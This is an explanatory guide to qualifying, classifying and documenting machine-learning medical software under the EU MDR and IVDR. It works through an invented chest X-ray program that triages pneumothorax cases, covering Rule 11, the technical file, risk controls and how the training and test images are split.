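# Technical documentation and clinical evaluation of machine-learning medical software under the EU MDR and IVDR

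## The two regulations, the software they cover and the risk classes

Two laws govern medical devices in the European Union. The MDR (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2017) covers devices in general, from bandages and pacemakers to software. The IVDR (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2017/746 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2017) covers in vitro diagnostic devices, which examine specimens from the body such as blood or tissue. Both date from 5 April 2017 and, as regulations, apply directly in every member state. A program that checks a scan or a blood result for disease usually falls under one of them, whether it uses machine learning or rules written by a programmer.

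Software follows much the same route to market as a physical device. The manufacturer is the company that markets the device under its own name, even if another firm wrote the code. It states the device's intended purpose, which is the use described in the labelling, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation, and determines the risk class from it. It then compiles the technical documentation, the file required by Annexes II and III of each regulation, to show how the device meets the general safety and performance requirements listed in Annex I. For nearly all devices above the lowest class, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a member state) assesses the device before sale. Finally, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the device's compliance with the law, and affixes the CE mark. The same rules apply to software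 supplied free of charge in the course of a commercial activity.

Clinical evidence takes up a large part of the file. Under the MDR, the manufacturer carries out a clinical evaluation, a planned and continuing process of gathering and judging data on the device's safety, performance and benefit to patients. The results go into a clinical evaluation report, whose IVDR counterpart is the performance evaluation report. In both reports, the manufacturer judges the device against the state of the art, meaning the current level of medical practice and technical capability. Much of the evidence for diagnostic software comes from comparing the program's output with a reference standard, the best available determination of what condition the patient had. A manufacturer can produce some of the text with a drafting tool, which may be a template, a script or a system built on a language model. A language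 model is an AI system that generates text from a prompt, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

Hospitals that build software for their own use have a partial exemption. They must still meet the relevant safety and performance requirements, but they are exempt from most of the MDR's other obligations if they keep the software within their own legal entity, work under a suitable quality system and can justify why no equivalent product on the market would serve their patients well enough. The MDR also applies to diagnostic services that a business offers online to people in the Union, even if the business and its server are outside Europe.

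### The worked example

A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which lets the lung collapse. Some are small and heal by themselves. In a tension pneumothorax, the trapped air presses on the heart and large vessels and can kill quickly. Emergency departments take many chest X-rays, so an image with a pneumothorax may wait in the radiologist's queue behind a dozen that show nothing urgent.

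Suppose a company has trained a neural network to find those images and move them up the queue. The company and its product are invented. Its statement of intended purpose runs:

> The software analyses frontal chest X-rays of adult patients in emergency departments and flags images with suspected pneumothorax to prioritise them in the radiologist's worklist. It does not mark or measure findings, or confirm or exclude pneumothorax. A radiologist reads every image, flagged or not.

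The intended purpose statement specifies the patients, the software's inputs and outputs, and who uses the outputs and for what. Changing any of these may change the risk class or the evidence needed.

### When software counts as a medical device

Under the MDR, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as the diagnosis, monitoring, prediction or treatment of disease. Software for lifestyle and well-being does not qualify. Neither does general-purpose software, even when it is used in a hospital, such as a spreadsheet in which a nurse records blood pressures.

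Manufacturers apply the definition using guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a body of member-state representatives chaired by the Commission. The MDCG first issued *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* in 2019, as MDCG 2019-11. Revision 1 came out on 17 June 2025 (European Commission, *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1*, 2025). Sobande (*European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)*, 2025) found no substantive changes. Sideri (*Revised guidance on classification of Medical Device Software in the EU*, 2025) also judged the core principles unchanged, though the text now expressly includes software that uses artificial intelligence. A marked-up draft of the revision from May 2025 (MDCG, *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, 2025) sets out five questions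 that can be applied in order to the pneumothorax program.

The first question is whether the product is software, meaning a set of instructions that turns input data into output data, and the pneumothorax program is. The second is whether the product is an accessory to another device, or drives or influences a piece of hardware. If so, the manufacturer treats it as an accessory or as part of that hardware. The pneumothorax program does not drive or influence the X-ray machine, so the manufacturer moves on to the third question, which is whether the software does more with data than store, archive, transmit, losslessly compress or simply search them. An archive that only keeps images and passes them on would be excluded here. The fourth question is whether the processing benefits individual patients, which would exclude a tool that counted pneumothorax cases across a region for an epidemiological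 study. The fifth question is whether the software has a medical purpose, and a program that picks out images with a suspected disease clearly does.

Two examples in the draft count against the argument that the company's product is administrative because it only sorts a list. Computer-aided detection systems, which analyse X-ray images automatically to suggest or exclude a condition, qualify as medical device software. So does a laboratory module that uses patient data to rate how critical each test is and reorders the queue, although the laboratory information system around it does not qualify. Sorting a worklist by how the lungs look, unlike sorting it by time of arrival, requires a judgement about the patient and is therefore more than administration.

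Whether software is a medical device depends on its purpose, regardless of how much harm it could cause. A harmless program with a medical purpose is therefore a medical device, and an invoicing program is not, even if its failure would stop a hospital from working. The manufacturer considers possible harm later, when determining the device's class.

A hospital system may contain billing, scheduling and record-keeping modules alongside one that calculates radiotherapy doses. Only the modules with a medical purpose need a CE mark as devices, and the manufacturer has to define the boundary between them and the rest of the system and tell users where it is. If a regulated module shows its results through the screen of an unregulated host program, the Medical Device Coordination Group expects the manufacturer to examine that screen as part of its usability and clinical performance evaluation,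 even though the host is outside the boundary. The pneumothorax program's flag, for example, appears in the hospital's own worklist viewer, and the patient doesn't benefit from the flag if the radiologist overlooks it because the viewer shows it in pale grey.

### Images of the patient, data from specimens

Once a manufacturer has established that its product is a device, it must determine which of the two regulations applies, and the guidance gives three steps for this. The manufacturer first considers whether the software provides information covered by the definition of an in vitro diagnostic device, such as information about a disease process or a predisposition to disease. If it does, and all the data come from in vitro diagnostic devices, the IVDR applies. If the data come from both kinds of device, the manufacturer determines which source substantially drives the result.

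Two examples in the draft fall under different regulations. One program estimates the risk of Down syndrome in a foetus from markers in the mother's blood and ultrasound measurements. The blood markers are decisive, so the IVDR applies. The other program uses breathing rate, heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation to compute a risk score meant to help keep patients out of intensive care. Users can add laboratory results, but the vital signs are decisive, so the MDR applies.

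Software that reads images can fall under either regulation, depending on whether the images show a specimen or the patient. Software that sorts microscope photographs of stained cervical smears into normal and suspicious falls under the IVDR, because a smear is a specimen. The pneumothorax program is an MDR device because it uses only chest X-rays, which are images of the patient.

### Rule 11

The MDR has four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest. Annex VIII contains 22 rules for assigning devices to them, and Rule 11 deals with software. Rule 11 has three parts, which the guidance labels 11a, 11b and 11c.

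Rule 11a applies to software that provides "information which is used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes". Such software is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if the decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Rule 11b puts software that monitors physiological processes in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital parameters, such as breathing or heart rate, whose variations could put the patient in immediate danger. Rule 11c puts all other software in class I. This version of Rule 11 is in force at the end of 2026, though the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) would amend Annex VIII.

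Some general provisions of Annex VIII also apply. The intended purpose determines the class. Software that drives hardware takes at least the hardware's class, and where several rules apply, the strictest is used. The guidance gives the example of a program that controls a laser scanner and analyses the images for melanoma. The scanner is in class IIa, but the program is in class III under Rule 11 because it diagnoses cancer.

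Taken literally, Rule 11a is severe, because many medical decisions may cause death if they rest on wrong information, however rarely that happens. COCIR (2017), a trade association for makers of medical imaging and health IT, objected within weeks of the law's adoption that the rule is based on the severity of harm and not its probability, so a product's class may correlate poorly with its risk. The objection has some force, since the MDR itself defines risk as the combination of probability and severity. In the 2025 draft, the MDCG softened the rule by interpreting the higher classes as covering software whose wrong information would make such harm "reasonably likely", a phrase that does not appear in Rule 11.

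The MDCG also borrowed a table from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a voluntary group of regulators. The table gives the MDR class under Rule 11a for each combination of how serious the patient's condition is and how much weight the software's output has in the decision.

| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
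|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Neither | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The examples in the draft show how the columns differ. Software that diagnoses acute stroke from images for treatment decisions is in class III because the condition is critical and the output is a diagnosis. A phone app that analyses the heartbeat, detects abnormalities and alerts a physician is in class IIb if its information is meant to guide the physician towards a diagnosis, because it drives the next step in care but does not provide the diagnosis itself. A program that ranks chemotherapy options for a specialist is in class IIa because, although cancer is as critical as stroke, the ranking only informs the choice of treatment.

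### Classifying the pneumothorax program

The first step is to rate the condition, and "critical" is the right row of the table for pneumothorax here. The program is for emergency patients and is meant to catch dangerous cases as well as mild ones, and the reason to buy it is that some of these patients cannot wait. Many cases are small and stable, but a "serious" rating on that basis, which would give class IIa, is hard to defend.

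The class also depends on how much the output influences care. The flag does not give the radiologist a conclusion, and the radiologist reads every image anyway, but it determines which image is read first and therefore affects how soon a patient gets a chest drain. If the network misses a pneumothorax, flagged images move ahead of it, and that patient may wait longer than without the software. "Drives clinical management" therefore fits better than "informs", and combined with "critical" it gives class IIb.

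This is an inference, because none of the draft's classification examples is a radiology worklist tool. The closest is the heartbeat app, which warns a physician and leaves the diagnosis open. A sceptical assessor could argue from the wording of Rule 11 that the program belongs in class III, because a late reading of a tension pneumothorax may cause death. The company would answer that the program only changes the order of readings that take place anyway, so it is possible but not reasonably likely that an error would cause a death. That is a decent argument, and the company should document it with its reasons. Class IIb is the likely result, and the rest of the worked example assumes it.

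If the manufacturer replaced "prioritises" in the statement of intended purpose, so that the software "diagnoses pneumothorax", the output would move one column to the left, next to the stroke software, and the device would be in class III. The code, the network's weights and the error rate would be unchanged.

Higher risk classes require stronger clinical evidence. For class IIb imaging software, the manufacturer specifies and justifies how much evidence its claims need, and a well-designed study on stored images may supply much of it. For class III devices, the MDR by default requires a clinical investigation, which is a study of the device in human subjects. The exceptions are mostly for modified versions of devices already on the market and for certain established products, a group that the Commission enlarged in 2026, according to the NSF's *European Commission Expands MDR Exemptions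 for Well-Established Implantable and Class III Devices* (2026). The notified body also has more to review in class III, where it examines the file of every device, whereas in class IIb it may examine only those of representative devices.

The evidence the company needs changes as well. To support "prioritises", it needs to know how many pneumothorax images the program flags, how many images it flags wrongly, and how much sooner radiologists read the correctly flagged ones. To support "diagnoses", it must show that a doctor could rely on the program's answer. That evidence has to cover faint cases at the top of the lung and skin folds that look like the edge of a collapsed lung, and it needs a stricter reference standard than one radiologist's opinion of the same X-ray.

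The intended purpose can also change without any edit to the official statement, because by definition it includes promotional material. A trade-fair banner with the words "diagnoses pneumothorax in seconds" can therefore contradict the instruction leaflet. The MDR separately forbids advertising that suggests uses beyond those the conformity assessment covered. Someone at the company has to check the brochures against the device's classification.

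A notified body has to verify the classification when it reviews an application. If the manufacturer instead writes "informs" to aim for class IIa, the notified body would probably ask why a hospital should pay for a flag that doesn't affect which patients are seen first.

### Why so little software is left in class I

The difference between class I and class IIa matters more to a small company than any other class boundary. A manufacturer draws up the file and signs the declaration on its own for class I software, but it needs a notified body for software in class IIa or higher.

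Hardly any software falls under Rule 11c, which covers whatever the rest of Rule 11 does not. The Medical Device Coordination Group reads the opening words of Rule 11a as a very general description of how all medical device software works, which is by providing information that somebody uses to make a decision. On that reading, Rule 11a covers prediction and prevention as much as diagnosis. For example, a program that analyses the stiffness of a person's arteries to help prevent disease is in class IIa, because its output could lead to the detection of a pathology. The table has no cell for class I, and its bottom row gives class IIa even when the condition is trivial and the output merely informs.

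The draft places two apps in class I. One calculates a woman's fertile days from her temperature and cycle to help her conceive, and the other turns symbols into spoken language for people who cannot talk. Neither gives information for a diagnosis or a therapy. COCIR's 2017 prediction that only software without a medical purpose could stay in class I was therefore slightly too strong. The fertility app can also be compared with the pneumothorax case, because Rule 15 puts software for contraception in class IIb. The same calculation is therefore two classes higher when the user wants to avoid a pregnancy.

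Diagnostic software cannot be classed below IIa, because any output about whether a patient has a disease provides information for a diagnostic decision.

### The classes of the IVDR

The IVDR has four classes, from A (lowest risk) to D (highest). It has its own classification rules and no counterpart to the table above, so a manufacturer cannot infer a class under one regulation from a class under the other. The class depends mainly on the purpose of the test. Software that operates a laboratory analyser takes the analyser's class, which may be A. Software that sorts cervical smears, estimates the risk of Down syndrome or determines a long-term blood sugar marker to diagnose diabetes is in class C. Software that interprets a test confirming HIV antibodies is in class D.

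If the company had built a program to find tuberculosis bacteria in microscope images of sputum, it would follow the IVDR's rules and put its clinical evidence in a performance evaluation report, even though the network might have much the same architecture.

### What binds and what only advises

The classification of the pneumothorax program relied on several kinds of text that differ in legal force. The regulations and their annexes, including Rule 11 and the general safety and performance requirements, are legally binding on everyone.

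Harmonised standards are technical documents from standards organisations on subjects such as risk management or the sterilisation of instruments. Once the Commission has published a reference to a European standard in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a device conforming to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. A manufacturer may use another method, but then has to prove that the device meets those requirements. The Commission adds to the list of published references in stages. The entries in European Commission (2026) include standards for steam sterilisers and medical gloves, and the DQS's *Updated EU harmonised standards under MDR* describes additions of 17 June 2026 on subjects such as biological evaluation and medical electrical equipment. A manufacturer therefore has to check that the edition it followed is on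 the list and what that edition covers, since conforming to a standard on software development, for example, creates no presumption that a neural network can detect a collapsed lung.

The Commission can also adopt common specifications where standards are missing or insufficient. These are stricter than standards, because a manufacturer must follow them unless it can justify a solution that is at least as safe and performs at least as well.

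MDCG guidance ranks lowest in this order. Each version of MDCG 2019-11 carries a notice that its views have no legal force and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding reading of EU law. The guidance also describes the table as illustrative. *Deciphering Rule 11*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, points out that Rule 11 does not explicitly mention the two ideas behind the table, the significance of the information and the healthcare situation. Whether the pneumothorax program falls in class IIb or class III depends entirely on the significance of the information.

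In practice, the guidance carries more weight than its notice suggests. The MDR requires notified bodies to take relevant guidance into consideration, even if the manufacturer does not claim to follow it. A company that departs from MDCG 2019-11 should therefore expect to explain why. Following the guidance gives a company a good argument, but does not guarantee that the argument will be accepted. If the company and its notified body cannot agree on the class, the national authority of the country where the company has its registered office decides. The Commission may also decide the class of a device or group of devices through a binding implementing act.

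## What the technical documentation must contain

After settling on class IIb, the company behind the pneumothorax program must compile the file that its notified body will assess. Annex II of the MDR divides the file into six parts: the device description, the information supplied to users, design and manufacturing, the general safety and performance requirements, risk management, and verification and validation. Annex III adds plans for monitoring the device after sale, and the EU's AI Act has its own documentation list.

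Annex II covers every kind of device. It mentions raw materials and sterility but not neural networks, so a manufacturer has to work out where to put a model's version or the name of the firm that trained it. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, helps with this in its *Best Practice Guidance for the Submission of Technical Documentation* (2026), which merges more than twenty of its members' guides and is now in its fourth version. The guide has no legal force, and a notified body may request more than it lists, but the people who assess files work for the organisations that wrote it.

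### The device description

The first part gives the device's name, identifier, intended purpose, users and patients. It explains how the device works, why it counts as a device and which classification rules apply, so the company can reuse its argument for class IIb. The manufacturer also describes novel features, variants, main components, earlier versions, similar devices on the market and any products the device works with.

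A product name is not enough to identify a machine-learning device. The company can retrain the network without changing the user interface, and it can change the score above which the program flags an image without retraining the network. It therefore defines release 2.3 of the program as a specific combination of model file 14, one flagging threshold, the code that prepares the images, and named versions of the operating system and software libraries. (These details, like the document numbers below, are invented.) Team-NB expects the manufacturer to explain its version numbering and to give the software version throughout the file. Otherwise, a reviewer who finds a test report on release 2.2 can't tell whether that release used the same network as release 2.3.

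The description also specifies which inputs the program accepts. The pneumothorax program accepts frontal chest X-rays of adults in DICOM, the usual file format for medical images. It rejects side views, images of children, images without a recorded age and files it cannot decode. The company must also describe what happens to a rejected image. Here the image keeps its place in the worklist and is marked "not analysed", so that nobody mistakes it for one the program checked and found unremarkable.

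According to Team-NB, the manufacturer needs data for every patient group, user and environment that it does not exclude. The guide gives use on a mountain top and in heavy rain as examples. X-rays taken at the bedside with a mobile machine are a more pressing case for the company. Its statement of intended purpose covers frontal chest X-rays in emergency departments and doesn't exclude bedside images, so the company needs evidence for them.

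Team-NB also advises manufacturers to state the intended purpose only in the documents that must contain it. Copies in other documents tend to become inconsistent as people edit them, and the guide lists conflicting versions among the causes of delay.

### What the user receives and sees

The second part contains the labels and instructions for use, in the languages accepted in each country of sale. Downloaded software has no packaging, so its label appears on screen. Team-NB also requests a draft declaration of conformity and the promotional material, with evidence for any claims in it.

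The company includes screenshots of the little that the pneumothorax program shows the radiologist: the flag, the "not analysed" mark and the message that appears when the program stops working. Without that last message, a radiologist might assume that a morning with no flags had no urgent cases. The instructions list the accepted and refused inputs and warn that an unflagged image may still show a pneumothorax. These warnings must match those in the risk management file and the clinical evaluation.

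### Who builds and trains the software

The third part covers the design stages, the manufacturing processes and every site where design or manufacturing takes place, including suppliers' sites. For the design stages, Team-NB prefers minutes and reports from reviews of the actual device. A general company procedure for product development does not show how this particular device was developed.

The build is software's closest equivalent to a production line. It automatically combines the code, libraries and model file into an installable package. The company describes the build and the computers it runs on, and shows how it checks that the package a hospital installs is identical to the one it tested. For machine-learning devices, Team-NB also wants the documentation to cover the processes, tools and environments used for training, testing and deployment, so the file should include the training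 code and its settings as well as the finished network.

Suppliers of machine-learning software can include a university spin-off that trained the first version of the network, a firm of radiologists that labelled the images and the provider of the cloud servers on which the program runs. For each critical supplier, Team-NB expects a name, an address, the service provided, a quality agreement and a certificate, usually to ISO 13485, the device industry's standard for quality management. A critical supplier without that certificate may face an extra audit.

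The file should also state who can retrain the network today. If the spin-off kept the training code and the company has only the finished weights, the company is legally responsible for a product it cannot correct by itself.

Annex II of the IVDR follows the same order with some differences. For example, it explicitly requires the design information for software to include an overview of the entire system.

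### The requirements table

In the fourth part, the manufacturer goes through the general safety and performance requirements one by one, normally in a table. Annex II prescribes what the table must show:

- whether each requirement applies, with an explanation if it does not
- the method used to demonstrate conformity
- the harmonised standards, common specifications or other solutions applied
- the precise identity of the documents that contain the evidence, and their location in the file

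For the pneumothorax program, many rows are short. The sterility requirements, for example, do not apply because the device has no physical parts, and the company must state that reason. Team-NB lists "not applicable" without a reason among the common faults.

Section 17.2 of Annex I takes more work. BSI (2023), a certification group that includes a notified body, counts it among the key requirements for software. The company's completed row, turned on its side to fit the page, looks like this:

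| Column | Entry for section 17.2 |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Develop and manufacture the software in accordance with the state of the art, taking into account the development life cycle, risk management (including information security), verification and validation |
| Applies? | Yes. The device consists entirely of software. |
| Method | Documented life-cycle process; risk and security analyses of release 2.3; tests against its specifications; validation with radiologists |
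| Standards | IEC 62304:2006 with Amendment 1:2015, applied in full, not harmonised; EN ISO 14971:2019 with A11:2021, applied in full, harmonised; IEC 81001-5-1:2021, applied in full, not harmonised; own protocol for validation, justified in VAL-01 |
| Evidence | Life cycle: SDP-01, version 5, 2 March 2026, sections 3–7 (folder 6.1). Risk: RMR-01, version 3, 11 May 2026, section 4 (folder 5). Security: SEC-02, version 2, 4 May 2026, sections 2–6 (folder 6.1). Verification: SVR-07, version 1, 20 April 2026, section 5 (folder 6.1). Validation: VAL-03, version 1, 8 May 2026, sections 4–6 (folder 6.1). |

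Validation has a separate entry because IEC 62304, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the software life cycle, does not cover validation or final release of the device, even when the device consists entirely of software (IEC, 2006). A row that cited only IEC 62304 would therefore look complete but omit part of the requirement.

Suppose the company had instead written "complies with ISO 14971" in the evidence column. Even if that were true, a reviewer could not tell from it which risks the company had accepted. ISO 14971, the standard for risk management, describes a process and leaves the manufacturer to decide which risks are acceptable, so two companies could follow it faithfully and reach opposite conclusions about the same defect. The reviewer has to judge what this company decided about this device, and needs the actual record to do so. The presumption of conformity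 doesn't remove that need, because it benefits only devices that conform to the standard, and the record is needed to show that they do.

OpenRegulatory's *Checklist* is a free template for the requirements table. For the duty to amend risk controls when new information requires it, the evidence column lists a "Risk Table", with no version, date or section. A template cannot supply these details because they depend on each manufacturer's records. If a manufacturer leaves the cell unchanged, the reviewer has to search the risk table for the evidence and guess which version applies.

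The same row can be used for the tuberculosis program under the IVDR, but with a different section number. A comparison table in the MDCG (2019) security guidance matches section 17.1 of Annex I of the MDR with section 16.1 of Annex I of the IVDR.

### Which standards are harmonised

Only one standard in the worked row, the one on risk management, creates a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's list of 17 June 2026 includes EN ISO 14971:2019 with its amendment A11:2021, and EN ISO 13485. It doesn't include IEC 62304, IEC 81001-5-1 on security or IEC 62366-1 on usability. MedTech Europe's *New harmonised standards for Medical Devices and In Vitro Diagnostics Regulations* (2026) counts 65 references under the MDR in total. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1231* (2026) made the June additions, which include no software standard. The Commission's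 July draft, *Commission Implementing Decision amending Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1182* (2026), would add standards for condoms and laser equipment but none for software.

The company can still rely on the unlisted standards, but it has to justify using them. Section 17.2 makes this easier because it requires the state of the art, which the Johner Institute, a medical software consultancy, considers the amended IEC 62304 to represent. If the company uses its own method instead, Team-NB expects it to show that the method is at least as good as the standard.

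The 2006 text of IEC 62304, as amended in 2015, remains current until a second edition is published. The Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the first committee draft of that edition had drawn almost 1,500 comments and that publication might not come until 2029. European standards bodies plan to prepare the new edition for harmonisation at the same time.

In a February 2026 letter, Team-NB (2026) proposed IEC 81001-5-1 as the basis for harmonisation on security. Team-NB opposed adding more detailed security rules to the MDR and IVDR, arguing that standards and guidance can adapt to new developments. IEC 81001-5-1 dates from 2021, and the IEC (2025) issued an interpretation sheet for it in December 2025.

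### Risk management

The fifth part of the file contains the benefit-risk analysis and the results of risk management. Annex I of the EU regulation requires a risk management plan for each device. The manufacturer identifies the hazards, estimates the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse, controls them, and revises the analysis based on experience from the market.

The manufacturer must first reduce risks as far as possible through safe design and manufacture, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then use warnings and training. It therefore can't rely on a warning in the manual to address a design weakness it could reasonably have corrected. "As far as possible" means without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. For example, the company could avoid missing any pneumothorax by flagging every X-ray, but the worklist would then stay in its original order and urgent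 cases would no longer be read sooner.

ISO 14971 turns these duties into a sequence of records. The plan sets the criteria for acceptable risk before the analysis begins. The analysis links each hazard to a hazardous situation and a possible harm, and estimates the probability and severity of that harm. The manufacturer then selects controls, checks that they are in place and work, and judges the remaining risk for each hazard and for the device as a whole.

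Team-NB finds that some manufacturers rate risks on unrealistic scales, such as one where "occasional" means once in every 10 to 100 cases. Harm to one in ten patients would normally count as frequent. Team-NB also objects to accepting a risk merely because its score falls in the green area of a chart.

In June 2026, ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, which gives guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. It does not cover devices that use large language models or other generative AI. The final draft, which ISO (2026) put to the vote in February, added no processes or requirements to ISO 14971. The draft recommends that the risk team include people who understand model training, the hospital's computer systems, usability and the clinical workflow. It also advises manufacturers to set the acceptance criteria for the model's performance at the start, because developers who have seen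 the test results may choose criteria that those results meet. The general guidance on ISO 14971, ISO/TR 24971:2020, is also under revision, and DIN's *Medical devices* (2026) dates that project to July 2026.

### Verification and validation

The sixth part holds the test evidence. Verification checks the software against its specifications, and validation checks whether the finished device serves its users for the intended purpose. Annex II requires the results of both and a critical analysis. For software, the results normally include tests done before release, both at the manufacturer and in a simulated or real user environment. They must address every hardware configuration and operating system named in the instructions. This matters for a neural network because different processors can round numbers differently, so an image with a score close to the threshold may be flagged on one computer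 and not on another. This part also includes the clinical evaluation report and the descriptions of the training and test data that Team-NB expects.

Team-NB also says that there "must be evidence" of compliance with the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, on subjects such as human oversight and fairness. Annex II contains no such requirement. A company can reasonably cite evidence already in the file, such as test results for different groups of patients, without writing a separate document on ethics.

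**Life-cycle records.** Most of the software evidence follows IEC 62304. It includes the development plan, software requirements, architecture, tests and release record, along with records of maintenance, changes and fault handling. The standard assigns software to safety class A, B or C according to the harm that a failure could contribute to. These classes are unrelated to the IVDR's risk classes. For this classification, the manufacturer assumes that the software will fail. Because a late reading can contribute to a death, the manufacturer chooses class C, which requires the most detailed records.

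One of the records is a list of "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP, meaning components that the manufacturer did not develop under its own controlled process. For the pneumothorax program, the list includes the library that runs the neural network. Team-NB expects the name, version and maker of each component and what the device needs from it. The release record lists all known faults and explains why the company can release the software despite each one. IEC 62304 does not cover model training, so the company adds its training records to the plan and gives the model file a version number like any other component.

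**Usability records.** IEC 62366-1 (2015, amended 2020) covers mistakes people make when using a device. The manufacturer describes the users and their working environment, identifies scenarios in which a mistake could cause harm, and improves the design through early tests. In a final test, called the summative evaluation, representative users work through the selected scenarios. For the pneumothorax program, these include a radiologist late in a night shift assuming that an unflagged image is normal, and a user overlooking a pale flag on a crowded screen.

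**Security records.** Under IEC 81001-5-1, the manufacturer looks for threats throughout the life of the software, builds in protection and tests it. An attacker might, for example, replace the model file or block the program's results from reaching the worklist. The manufacturer records each threat with its control and test. Team-NB expects a penetration test by an outside firm where necessary. The manufacturer must also monitor the components on its SOUP list for new vulnerabilities. If it uses a cloud provider, the file should state who reports security problems to whom.

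### A missed pneumothorax on a portable film

Hospitals often use a mobile machine to X-ray patients who are too ill to stand. Radiologists call the result a portable film, although it is now usually digital. When a patient is lying down, air from a pneumothorax tends to collect at the front of the chest and near the base of the lung. The image may then lack the thin line at the top of the lung that shows many pneumothoraces on upright images. If the network was trained mostly on upright images, it may give a pneumothorax without that line a low score.

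The company's risk file lists this as hazard H-12. The cause is the network's weak performance on portable films, and the hazardous situation is that an image with an unflagged pneumothorax stays unread while the radiologist reads newer, flagged images. The possible harm is a delayed chest drain and, in the worst case, death.

An obvious control would be to exclude portable films from the intended purpose and have the program refuse them. This would spare the company the work of proving that the network can read them, but it would not remove the hazard. Refused images would still wait in the same queue, and flagged upright images would still move ahead of them. The patients affected would be among the sickest in the department. The company therefore keeps portable films within the intended purpose and adopts three controls:

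| Control | Where the company implements it | Test that it exists | Test that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower flagging threshold for portable films | Software requirement SRS-41 | ST-88: the program applies the lower threshold | VAL-03, section 5: share of pneumothoraces flagged on portable films |
| After 30 minutes, an unflagged image moves ahead of newer flagged ones | Software requirement SRS-44 | ST-91: the image moves at the set time | SIM-02: replay of past worklists to measure waiting times |
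| Warning that a missing flag does not exclude pneumothorax, especially on portable films | Instructions, section 6.2, and worklist screen | LAB-04: the text is present in every language | USE-05: radiologists explain what an unflagged portable film means |

The last two columns address Team-NB's complaint that risk files often fail to show which record proves that a control exists and which proves that it is effective. Test ST-88, for example, could pass even if the lower threshold hardly improved detection. The warning also needs its own evidence, because Team-NB expects manufacturers to test whether users understand warnings used as risk controls.

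The first control depends on information in the image file about how the X-ray was taken. Hospitals sometimes leave this blank, in which case the program treats the image as a portable film. The lower threshold also produces more false flags, which push other patients' images back in the worklist. The company records this as a new hazard, H-19, and measures it in the same replay of past worklists.

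The program will still fail to flag some pneumothoraces on portable films. To judge this residual risk, the company estimates how often this happens and how often the extra wait would harm the patient. It compares the result with the criterion in its risk management plan and weighs it against the time saved for patients whose images the program flags correctly. A radiologist on the risk team helps make the decision. If the company accepts the risk, the MDR requires it to tell users, which it does in section 6.2 of the instructions.

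The document numbers let a reviewer follow H-12 from the risk file to a requirement, a test and a sentence in the instructions, or work back from a test to the reason for it. Team-NB calls the table that holds these links a traceability matrix. The matrix also shows the company which tests to repeat after a change. If a retrained network replaces model file 14, the company has to repeat the detection test in VAL-03 and the worklist replay in SIM-02. ST-91 checks only the 30-minute rule, so its result still holds if the company can show that the code for the rule and the software around it have not changed.

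## Documenting the training data, the model and its test results

The detection test in VAL-03 depends on which images are used and who labelled them. Annex II of the MDR requires test results with a critical analysis, and section 17.2 of Annex I requires software to be developed and manufactured in line with the state of the art. Neither specifies how many X-rays the company needs, who should label them, or whether one hospital may supply images for both training and testing. Notified bodies, standards committees and international regulators have published more specific documents, but none is legally binding.

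### Where the expectations come from

The most detailed list for the EU is a questionnaire, Team-NB and IG-NB's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024). IG-NB, the alliance of German notified bodies, drafted the earlier versions alone. The first joint version is dated 14 November 2024. Team-NB (2026) listed version 1.1, dated 10 December 2024, as the active version on 30 June 2026. The questionnaire covers devices under both the MDR and the IVDR. Version 1 leaves the AI Act's separate duties on data to a later revision.

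Most of the questions in the questionnaire are about the manufacturer's processes, for example whether it has justified the number of images it used. None sets a minimum accuracy. Team-NB suggests that manufacturers use the questionnaire to assess themselves.

Under each question, the notified bodies cite any law or standard that supports it. For five of the eight questions on labelling, they cite none. For the other three, they cite BS/AAMI 34971, a guide to risk management for machine learning. Their expectations for labels therefore rest mainly on their own view of best practice, even though every accuracy figure in the file depends on the labels. A newer IEC document, *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (IEC PAS 63621, 2026), provides a framework for managing the data used to train, test or validate a medical device's model.

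IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) sets out ten international principles in about two pages. *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (Al-Faruque and Mezher, 2025) describes them as practically identical to those that the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada presented in 2021. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a consultation draft from April, goes into more detail. Individual notified bodies also publish lists of what to submit, such as BSI's *MDR Documentation Submission* (2026).

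A company that ignores these documents has to show by some other route that it met section 17.2.

### The images and their origin

The company divides its images into three sets. (All the figures for the pneumothorax program are invented.)

| Set | Hospitals | Images | With pneumothorax | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A to F | 82,000 | 4,900 | Setting the network's weights |
| Tuning | A to F, other patients | 9,000 | 540 | Choosing the network and the threshold |
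| Test | G, H and J | 1,000 | 200 | A single test of release 2.3 |

Machine-learning engineers often call the data used for tuning the "validation set", so a device reviewer who reads "validation accuracy 96%" may mistake a tuning result for evidence about the finished product. The IMDRF's 2026 draft repeats earlier advice to avoid using "validation" to mean tuning.

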